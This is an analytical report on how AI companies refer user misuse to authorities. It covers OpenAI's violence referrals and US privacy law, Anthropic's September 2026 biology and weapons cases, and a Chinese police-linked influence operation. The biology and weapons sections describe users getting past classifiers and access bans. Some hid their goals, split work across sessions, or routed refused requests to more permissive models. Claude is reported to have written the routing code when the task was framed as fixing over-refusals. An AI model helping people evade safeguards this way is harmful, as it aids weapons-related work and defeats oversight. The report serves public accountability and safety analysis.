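The second story OpenAI linked to was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It is probably the case of a 25-year-old former financial analyst who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. Here the police found other evidence. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that the police identified the woman from information the FBI had forwarded and learned that the man had been sending her anonymous texts since they broke up. The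 police arrested him in May, and he pleaded guilty. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* gives the sentence as eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

A French case that OpenAI did not cite ended differently. On 3 April 2026, an elite police unit in Strasbourg arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted France through Pharos, the country's portal for reporting illegal online content. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only asked a chatbot questions. The news aggregator Particle News reports that he had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized against his will after being in custody. It does not say how the FBI learned of the conversation.

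It is hard to say whether the Strasbourg alert was a false alarm. The man had committed no crime that prosecutors would charge, but he may have been dangerous, or may mainly have needed treatment. A lab that publishes outcome figures should therefore not count arrests as successes and everything else as mistakes.

### Why a lower threshold multiplies mistakes

Very few people who write about violence will ever attack anyone, so even careful reviewers will refer many more harmless people than dangerous ones. The ratio gets worse quickly as they lower the threshold for referral.

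As an invented example, suppose a lab's software flags 100,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and 20 of the account owners later attack someone. Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer half of the future attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Under a loose one, they refer 80% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else.

| Invented example | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
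| Future attackers referred, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Other users referred, out of 99,980 | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| Referrals that concern a future attacker | 1 in 11 | 1 in 126 |

Under the loose threshold, the reviewers find six more attackers, but the police also receive the names of about 1,900 more people who would have hurt nobody, or more than 300 for each additional attacker. The reviewers in this example are quite good, since even under the loose threshold they correctly leave alone 98% of the harmless users. The false reports are so numerous almost entirely because the reviewers have so many harmless users to sort through.

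Whether the trade is worth it depends on what the police do with a referral. Many people would accept 300 short conversations with an officer to prevent a school shooting, but hardly anyone would accept 300 detentions of 54 days. Police can also check a name against records the company does not have, such as firearms licences and earlier calls to the same address, and drop most cases without visiting anyone. A looser threshold is therefore much easier to defend where the police have enough staff to make those checks.

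The lab also needs enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. If a company lowers its threshold without hiring more reviewers, each case gets less attention, and both false alarms and missed threats are likely to increase.

### The Stored Communications Act

American privacy law also limits what a lab can tell the police. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. Authorities normally need a warrant to obtain them.

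One of the Act's exceptions allows a provider to disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require a lab to disclose messages in these cases.

OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible risk" closely resembles this exception, which may help to explain the old threshold. The more a lab relies on a general pattern, with no target or date, the harder it is to argue that the danger was urgent. But the law leaves room for judgement, because it depends on what the provider honestly believed, not on whether the belief turned out to be true.

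The exception also applies to disclosures to federal, state or local authorities in the United States. This may be one reason OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. The Act restricts the disclosure of account details, such as a name or an email address, much less when the recipient is a foreign agency. A lab could therefore probably give the RCMP a name directly, but would have more difficulty sharing the conversation that shows why the name matters.

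The Act may not cover chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for services that let people send each other messages and services that store or process customers' data. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's software, not to another person, so OpenAI is arguably the recipient of the message, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The protection for stored or processed data is also weaker if the provider may use the data for its own purposes, as many chatbot companies do when they train new models on conversations. But a chatbot does process data for the public over a network, which is close to the Act's literal wording.

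If chatbots fall outside the Act, labs are freer to report threats, but users lose a protection that most of them probably assume they have. The company's privacy policy would then matter much more. Congress could remove the doubt by naming chatbots in the law, and could also clarify when a risk with no specific date counts as an emergency.

### When the authorities ask first

Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes an early case in which a US Department of Homeland Security unit that investigates child sex crimes asked OpenAI to identify a user.

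OpenAI counts three types of request separately. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for a user's name, email address or payment details. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. In an emergency request, the police ask OpenAI to disclose data voluntarily to prevent death or serious injury. The table combines OpenAI's report for late 2025 with newer totals from its *Trust & transparency* page. The newer totals do not show how often OpenAI handed over data.

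| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests more than doubled in six months, to 794. The table leaves out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for late 2025.

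OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025. The report doesn't explain why, and the reasons may be harmless, such as police asking about someone who had no account. Still, the low number suggests that the company does not hand over conversations just because an officer calls something an emergency.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 146 content requests it received in the first half of the year. The periods differ, and one case can appear in both counts because police may follow up a referral with a warrant for the rest of the account. Even so, OpenAI now seems to report users for violence at least as often as authorities request account contents. Published criteria and figures are more important for referrals than for requests because no outsider reviews a referral before OpenAI sends it, whereas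 a judge normally reviews a warrant before anyone sees the messages.

### Should the law require a warning?

The phrase "duty to warn" comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

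Giansante wants a legal duty for AI companies and compares them to health professionals and to banks, which must report transactions that may involve money laundering. The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while a lab has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But nobody proposes that OpenAI should assess every user. A duty could begin once trained reviewers have read a user's messages and found them alarming enough for a ban, as OpenAI's reviewers had with this user in June 2025.

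The strongest argument for a duty to report is that companies are poorly placed to choose the threshold for reporting. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" and asked for a binding national minimum standard for every company. Without one, each lab can set its own threshold and faces no legal penalty for setting it badly. Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He proposes that chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports like those banks file.

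Zadig replies that requiring a company to do this might make it an agent of the government and bring its searches under the Fourth Amendment, as could happen with child abuse material. A narrow law could probably avoid this problem by requiring companies to report only what they have already found, but a company that wants fewer obligations could then look less.

Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, warns that more reports might overwhelm the police. Experience with CyberTipline reports supports his warning. AI companies also have less clear information to report than banks do. A bank transfer has a date, an amount and two account holders, while a violent conversation may be very ambiguous and linked only to an email address.

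OpenAI itself emphasises the privacy objection. It told The New York Times that a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who meant no harm. A duty to report could also discourage people from telling chatbots about violent thoughts that they are ashamed to tell anyone else. Some of these people are looking for a way to stop, but if they expect the police, they may say nothing, and the chatbot cannot calm them down or direct them to help. Counts of referrals would not show this harm. Therapists have faced a similar risk since *Tarasoff*, and patients still talk to them, but a patient can ask a therapist what would trigger a report, while a chatbot user has only the words "imminent and credible" to go on.

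Companies would also do more police work. Reviewers at a private firm in one country would decide which residents of another to report to the authorities. In some countries, the police may treat a political threat, or a joke about one, very harshly. OpenAI's referrals already have this effect without any legal duty, so the objection applies to referrals in general. A law could reduce the problem by defining what companies must report and to whom, and by letting an independent body check their decisions. In February, Canadian officials and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone called the police.

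On balance, the case for a narrow duty is better than that for a broad one. The duty would apply when a company's human reviewers have banned someone for violence and believe the person may seriously hurt others. The company would have to share both sides of the conversation and give a reason for the referral. A company that only suspects something could still decide for itself whether to make a referral. If the reports of the staff debate are right, the duty would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. It would not require any company to search more conversations than it does now.

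### The lawsuits and the bills

British Columbia sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. This allegation goes further than the reports of a debate among employees. Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, quotes the complaint: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province would have to show more than that OpenAI should have made the call. It is uncertain what the police would have done in June 2025 about a worrying conversation that mentioned no date, or whether a police visit then would still have mattered the following February.

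The conversations would help answer this, but Attorney General Niki Sharma says OpenAI refused to give them to the province. The victims and their families had already brought dozens of claims in California. In mid-September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Sharma replies that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. No court had tested any of the allegations when the province filed its suit.

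Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. In February the federal minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the government was preparing an update to that law and other bills on AI safety, but he gave no date. In late September Sharma was still pressing Ottawa, this time to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A Canadian duty to report would also have to be compatible with American law. If it required OpenAI to send conversations to the RCMP when there was no emergency, the company might have to break the Stored Communications Act to comply. A duty to report only the account holder's name and the general nature of the threat would be easier to reconcile with the Act, and the police could then request the conversation through the courts.

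## Biology and weapons: Anthropic's disclosures of September 2026

Unlike a threat of violence, which describes a crime, most of the worrying biology that AI companies see looks like ordinary science. A company that reports it may be reporting a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 gives an unusually full account of how it handled such cases. One chapter describes five biological research projects, and another describes six attempts to develop, buy or study conventional weapons.

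Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also called Anthropic's 154-page report the industry's first known such admission. A July press story described ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens, but it relied largely on employees and outside experts, so Anthropic's claim seems right.

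### Five biology projects

The scientists in all five cases got around Anthropic's ban on using Claude from certain countries. The most elaborate case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request to draft a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Biologists call work that gives an organism a new or stronger property gain-of-function research. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

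Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform routed its traffic through American servers to hide its origin and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention. Outside that service, its developers also used accounts they had bought from resellers or set up under false identities. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered.

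Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The classifier had stopped the chikungunya project's grant application, but Claude still edited the project's research write-ups, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

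In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution and probably had physical access to virus samples. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which the company estimates provided mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the work on these models, though it describes no failed attempts to use stronger ones.

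Claude gave the third project much more help. A reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The application was for a state-linked laboratory that studies orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox. Its stated aim was to understand how these viruses disable immune defences and to weaken one of the viruses, so the classifiers let the request through. The same knowledge could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

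The last two researchers worked on toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One built a catalogue of venom molecules, and software to design improved versions of them, to find new painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the catalogue could also help someone design paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

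Anthropic's classifiers barely interfered with the toxin projects, and the company says this was by design. It built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Experts looking for new compounds ask different questions, and the answers may lead to a medicine.

These cases do not show that Claude brought anyone close to a weapon. Even with a complete grant application, a scientist would still have much to do before producing an altered virus. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access rules, and it does not claim that an attack is imminent.

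The company also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic already distrusted, so its results cannot be used to estimate how common worrying research is among Claude's users. They do suggest that if the company reported every project at these institutions to a government, most of the reports would concern harmless work.

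### Six weapons projects

The purpose of the weapons projects is much clearer. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude refused many requests, but the group hid its goals and split the work into many sessions.

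The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia.

A small team of Russian freelancers developed software for a swarm of explosive drones designed to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained the drones' image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine. The work got as far as tests in simulation and on real circuit boards. The team said it had funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team used eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to it only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator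 reviewing any one of those eight alone would have found nothing wrong.

Two of the Chinese cases also involved weapons development. One user had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system that intercepts torpedoes, and told it to criticise each draft as a hostile expert would. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a defence manufacturer that wanted to supply the Chinese navy. Another user, whom Anthropic considers a military researcher, built software that analyses an enemy's radars and air defences and ranks them by which to suppress first. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases, Patriot missile batteries and a command bunker.

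The remaining two users did not develop weapons. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods despite trade controls. Each request for a price looked ordinary, and he disguised the final customer in his emails, but in briefings to his director he openly described the plan as a way around the controls. In China, a self-described defence intelligence writer with a three-person team gathered public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and had Claude draft briefings for senior officials.

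### What Anthropic says it shared

The table lists the recipients Anthropic names in its account of each case. The last row comes from another chapter, about a user linked to Iran who collected public data on US naval forces to recommend targets.

| Case | Recipients named | Other steps described |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | Affected AI labs and government authorities | Bans; partners helped take down the relay networks |
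| Bird flu | None | Ban, better safeguards |
| Orthopoxvirus application | None | Ban, better safeguards |
| Venom catalogue | None | Ban, better safeguards |
| Redesigned toxins | None | Ban, better safeguards |
| Guided rocket, Yemen | Public- and private-sector partners | Bans |
| Drone swarm, Russia | None | Bans, better safeguards |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | None | Ban, better safeguards |
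| Air-defence targeting, China | None | Bans, better safeguards |
| Procurement, Russia | None | Ban, better safeguards, watch for new accounts |
| Microwave weapons, China | None | Ban, better safeguards, watch for related accounts |
| Naval targeting, Iran | Government authorities | Ban, new detection methods |

Anthropic may well have shared more than the individual accounts mention, so "None" does not prove that it told nobody. The report's general statement about sharing "where appropriate" covers every case, and the weapons chapter adds that Anthropic informed other companies when it found a group using their platforms too.

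Still, the omissions are puzzling. The United States government would presumably want to know that a Chinese military researcher was ranking targets in Taiwan, and that the list included the headquarters of a regional combatant command. The procurement case names no recipient either, although customs officers could use the intermediaries' names to stop a shipment. Anthropic may have informed the authorities in both cases and chosen not to mention it. If so, it could add a sentence such as "we informed government authorities in June" without revealing anything to the people it had banned.

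None of the three accounts that do mention public bodies names an agency or country, or specifies whether the recipient got a summary, the user's account details or whole conversations. Only the chikungunya account gives a date, May 2026, which shows that the authorities knew of the case about four months before the public did.

### Dual use and unprovable intent

Knowledge is dual use when it can serve both good and harmful ends. A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals can help doctors recognise a dangerous strain early or help someone create one. An AI company may therefore read every message in such a project and still not know its purpose. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said about the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

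The scientists themselves may not know that they are working on weapons. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Experts disagreed about whether the five cases showed state weapons development. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release, told The New York Times that it gave examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. He pointed out that the pathogens are current public health threats and that the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.

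Koblentz has the better argument. Weber's phrase implies a purpose that the published evidence neither confirms nor rules out, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The scientists' efforts to hide are weaker evidence than they may seem. Anthropic blocks entire countries, so everyone there who wants to use Claude has to disguise their location, including people who study crop diseases. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help their American and European colleagues get. The vague progress reports in the toxin case are harder to explain this way, because a location block is no reason to obscure a toxin's name, though a scientist may do so to protect unpublished work.

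Dual use makes the usual criteria for a referral hard to apply. OpenAI's criteria require an imminent risk, which a grant application does not present. Anthropic writes that in a simpler world malicious users would state their intent and the company would report them to the authorities. In the chikungunya case, nobody had stated a harmful aim, but Anthropic informed governments because of the combination of the research subject and the military institute.

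That seems a sensible standard, provided the recipient can use the information. Koblentz says that to judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. An AI company knows little of this, while an intelligence agency may know much of it but not what the scientist asked Claude.

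Mistakes are also harder to correct than in cases of threatened violence. Police can visit a man who wrote about killing his classmates, and may find that he is writing a novel. No agency can simply visit a foreign military institute, so a harmless virologist may remain under suspicion for years. An AI company that reports such a case should therefore clearly state both what it knows and what it does not know.

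### Names, countries and dangerous details

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists' institutions and countries. It said that these were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and that identifying them or their labs could expose them to harm. A scientist named in a report on biological weapons could lose collaborators or the right to travel. One who typed details of a state project into an American chatbot could also be in serious trouble at home.

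Anthropic was right not to publish the names of people and institutions. A company cannot take back a public accusation, and press coverage can quickly turn a suspicion into one. The Washington Examiner wrote that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. If Anthropic had named a laboratory, that sentence would have accused identifiable people.

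The case for withholding the countries' names is weaker. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Anthropic allows use from all but a few regions, and that the exceptions include China, Iran and Russia. Readers therefore had a short list of suspect countries, and scientists in all of them came under suspicion. But few virologists work at military institutes in any one country, so naming the country in the chikungunya case might have come close to identifying the people involved.

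Anthropic left countries out of its biology chapter but named them in its weapons cases, even where it could not identify the organisation involved. The difference makes sense, since a guided rocket is clearly a weapon and "China-based" identifies almost nobody. The omission may also have avoided a diplomatic quarrel. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's foreign ministry did respond to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month, but about his call for the United States to restrain Chinese AI.

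Anonymity prevents outsiders from checking the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see. They have to trust a company that also uses the cases to argue for its own policies, such as data retention and restricted access to its best models. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing independent experts the complete evidence in confidence and publishing their conclusions. It could ask Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who both reviewed the report before its release.

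The company also left out research techniques and most of the exact biological agents. This limits another danger, known as an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Suppose a user combines two published findings into a method that nobody has written down before. If a lab describes that method in a threat report, it publishes the method, and no ban can undo that. A vaguer description, such as "the user sought to make a virus more transmissible", warns other companies without teaching anyone the method.

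Information hazards affect confidential sharing as well. A warning about a malicious web domain becomes more useful as more defenders receive it and block the domain, so a lab has good reason to send it to thousands of them. But details of a dangerous experiment help only the few people who can assess them, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. For biology, a lab should probably send the details to one competent agency and give everyone else a general description.

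In February 2026, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance explained which biological data pose meaningful risks. Some developers were making their "best guess" about what to exclude from training. A company deciding how much of a virologist's conversation to disclose has to guess in much the same way.

A threat report can also reveal how safeguards work. Anthropic's biology chapter describes what its classifiers concentrate on, what they let through, and how one platform's operators found a more permissive model for the requests that were blocked. Some of this may help people evade the classifiers. But those operators had already learned it by trial and error, an opportunity that other labs and the public did not have.

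### Secrecy, missing conversations and the cost of candour

Governments are limited in what they can say in return. In the United States, officials may share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and need to know it. If Anthropic tells an intelligence agency about a military institute that studies chikungunya, the agency may know whether the institute runs a secret weapons programme or only makes vaccines for soldiers. But it may have to keep silent, since an answer could reveal what the agency watches and how.

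As a result, the lab may never find out which of its suspicions were correct. Without knowing this, it cannot improve its criteria, and it may go on banning vaccine researchers while it misses more dangerous people. Security clearances for a few employees would help, although those employees could not freely explain to their colleagues why a particular user should be banned.

Zero data retention is a more basic problem. The platform in the chikungunya case used it to hide what the scientists asked. Anthropic probably learned as much as it did because the developers also used other accounts. After the bans, the platform's customers kept using Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule began with Claude Fable 5, and none of the biology cases involved a Fable model.

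A company may also suffer for being frank about weak safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after a White House directive. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials worried users could get around the model's protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the order's severity partly to personality clashes between the company and officials.

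Nothing suggests that the directive resulted from anything Anthropic had reported about biology. But every lab has now seen that the government may issue such a directive when it loses confidence in a model's safeguards. A lab that tells officials in detail how users defeated its filters might give them grounds for another. Reporting only the cases in which the filters worked would be safer for the lab, but Anthropic, to its credit, published several in which they failed.

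### What OpenAI and others do

The best-known biology queries to ChatGPT were far less subtle. On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked the chatbot how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The queries had surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT the previous summer. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026).

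Some users received step-by-step answers that employees said even high school biology students could follow. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises this part of the investigation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk because the model might help people with little education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers.

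OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). The company's policy allows this. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that misuse can lead to suspension and further investigation, and that "in egregious cases, we may notify relevant law enforcement". It does not define "egregious" or commit the company to notifying law enforcement in any case. Google does not appear to have published a comparable policy on biology.

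It is unclear whether OpenAI was wrong not to report these users. Many of them were presumably curious or writing crime fiction, and the police could have done little with hundreds of such names. Pearl's article also suggests that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. But a few of the users may have had a victim in mind. A lab should treat a question about poison that mentions a possible victim as a threat of violence and judge it by the criteria for such threats. The public does not know how many of the conversations would have met those criteria, or whether anyone at OpenAI checked.

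OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid the question of intent by checking who the user is. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their planned uses before OpenAI grants them access to its models for legitimate biology. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the company still monitors them and blocks anything associated with weapons. Anthropic now considers such programmes the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities, and Weber also wants to limit these capabilities to trusted researchers.

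Vetting would also make reports to governments more useful, because the lab would know from the start which institution is responsible for an account. But it excludes some people. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher complains that the filters delay every exchange and sometimes block harmless requests, and that small laboratories often cannot get the business contracts that access requires. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, but they describe a real drawback. Vetting by one company also does little if a platform can send refused questions to another company's model.

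Several experts and politicians were troubled that Anthropic had acted voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out that no US policy required developers to test their models for biological risks to national security. No law required Anthropic to publish the cases either. The Texas congressman Greg Casar responded by calling for a ban on catastrophic uses of AI, such as creating biological weapons. These responses concerned future rules, and no government appears to have said publicly what it did with Anthropic's information.

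### Early sight of foreign programmes

Anthropic claims that AI companies will see threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack" the means to see. Basu (2026) similarly calls frontier labs "unlikely intelligence agencies" in *Anthropic report*.

The weapons cases support the claim best. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and private investigators mostly learned about such programmes from public sources and recovered hardware. Anthropic saw a group in Yemen ask, a few hours after a test, why its rocket had failed. It also saw a Russian buyer explain to his director which trade controls he was evading and how. Investigators would normally need an informant or an intercepted message to learn this.

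However, a lab sees only the work people use its model for. Anthropic concedes that its view of the whole Yemeni programme was limited. It also had to rely on what users wrote about themselves, and people exaggerate to chatbots. Governments may have known about some of these projects from satellites or intercepted communications, but secrecy prevents them from saying so. The claim that labs see what governments cannot is therefore plausible, but nobody outside those governments can test it.

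The value of sharing observed biological misuse depends on how long a company has to notice a project. *Risky Business*, an article by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites OpenAI's finding that making a successful weapon would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months, which would make detection feasible. The bird flu researcher's thousands of messages fit that description, but the orthopoxvirus application took about an hour and came from an account with more than a dozen other customers. Although writing an application is not the same as making a weapon, a scientist who needs only occasional help from several models will leave few traces with any one company.

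Anthropic may also see less misuse as people move to models that they run themselves. The user who listed targets in Taiwan had already connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. A foreign military that reads Anthropic's report has a reason to keep its next project away from American companies, and open-weight models, which are improving quickly, give it the means to do so.

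When a lab bans an account, it stops helping the project but also loses sight of it. Anthropic learned that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal only because the platform's operator returned after the first bans. A lab that finds a foreign weapons programme might ask the responsible agency whether to close the account at once or monitor it briefly. Monitoring would be defensible only if the safeguards reliably blocked dangerous requests. In the Yemen case they did not, and each further day of access could have helped the users improve a missile.

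## Influence operations: OpenAI's report on a user linked to Chinese police

Unlike the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, who never said whether they meant harm, people who run propaganda often state their intent because they have to report to somebody on their work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". These combined influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, with harassment of the Chinese government's critics.

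### The refused plan and the status reports

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's prime minister. The user proposed six tactics. Operators would post hostile comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, and pose as foreign residents to complain by email about her views on immigration. They would also stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

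ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, and it did. The report covered every line of attack except Inner Mongolia, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) mentions only the refusal in its headline.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort. According to one, 300 people in the user's province worked on such operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used thousands of accounts and over 100 tactics, and were active on more than 300 foreign platforms. They claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against one critic, Hui Bo, to get his X account restricted, and to have created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find the fakes. In another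 case, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

### How OpenAI checked the claims

Officials tend to overstate their own work, so OpenAI's investigators searched public websites for traces of it. The user's report on Takaichi named a Japanese hashtag, roughly "right-wing symbiont", that was rare enough to search for. From late October, it appeared on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside memes on the report's themes. Many of the accounts were only days old. In November, a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes.

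One X account connected this campaign to the others. It had used the hashtag in November, and ten months earlier it had insulted two other targets that the user named, the dissident Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported on such obituaries in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted one. OpenAI could not check what happened offline, including the story about the immigration officials.

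None of the posts OpenAI matched to the user's claims appeared to come from OpenAI's models. X or YouTube could have found the fake accounts without OpenAI's help, but they could not have seen the reports describing what the accounts were for.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign against Takaichi. No YouTube video had more than four views, most of the posts on X and Pixiv had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But the user also reported low engagement for other work, in which fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

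### The Breakout Scale

Researchers use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation spreads. Ben Nimmo published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. He is now a principal investigator at OpenAI, according to CyberScoop. The table gives the rating that OpenAI or Anthropic assigned to each example.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
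| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising company |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Invented news videos for villagers in Bangladesh |
| Four | Mainstream media | Articles defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina |
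| Five | Politicians or celebrities | A Russian hoax involving schools in Peru |
| Six | A change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None |

OpenAI rated three other operations in its February report, but not this one. The Takaichi campaign seems to belong in Category Two, which OpenAI has described as "activity on multiple platforms, but little evidence that real people picked up" the content.

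The scale measures audience, so it does not suit the harassment of dissidents. A false warning from an immigration official reaches only one person, but it may still frighten that person into silence. The user's reports mentioned dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. A government that used the scale to decide which reports to read first would put these cases near the bottom.

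### Whom OpenAI told

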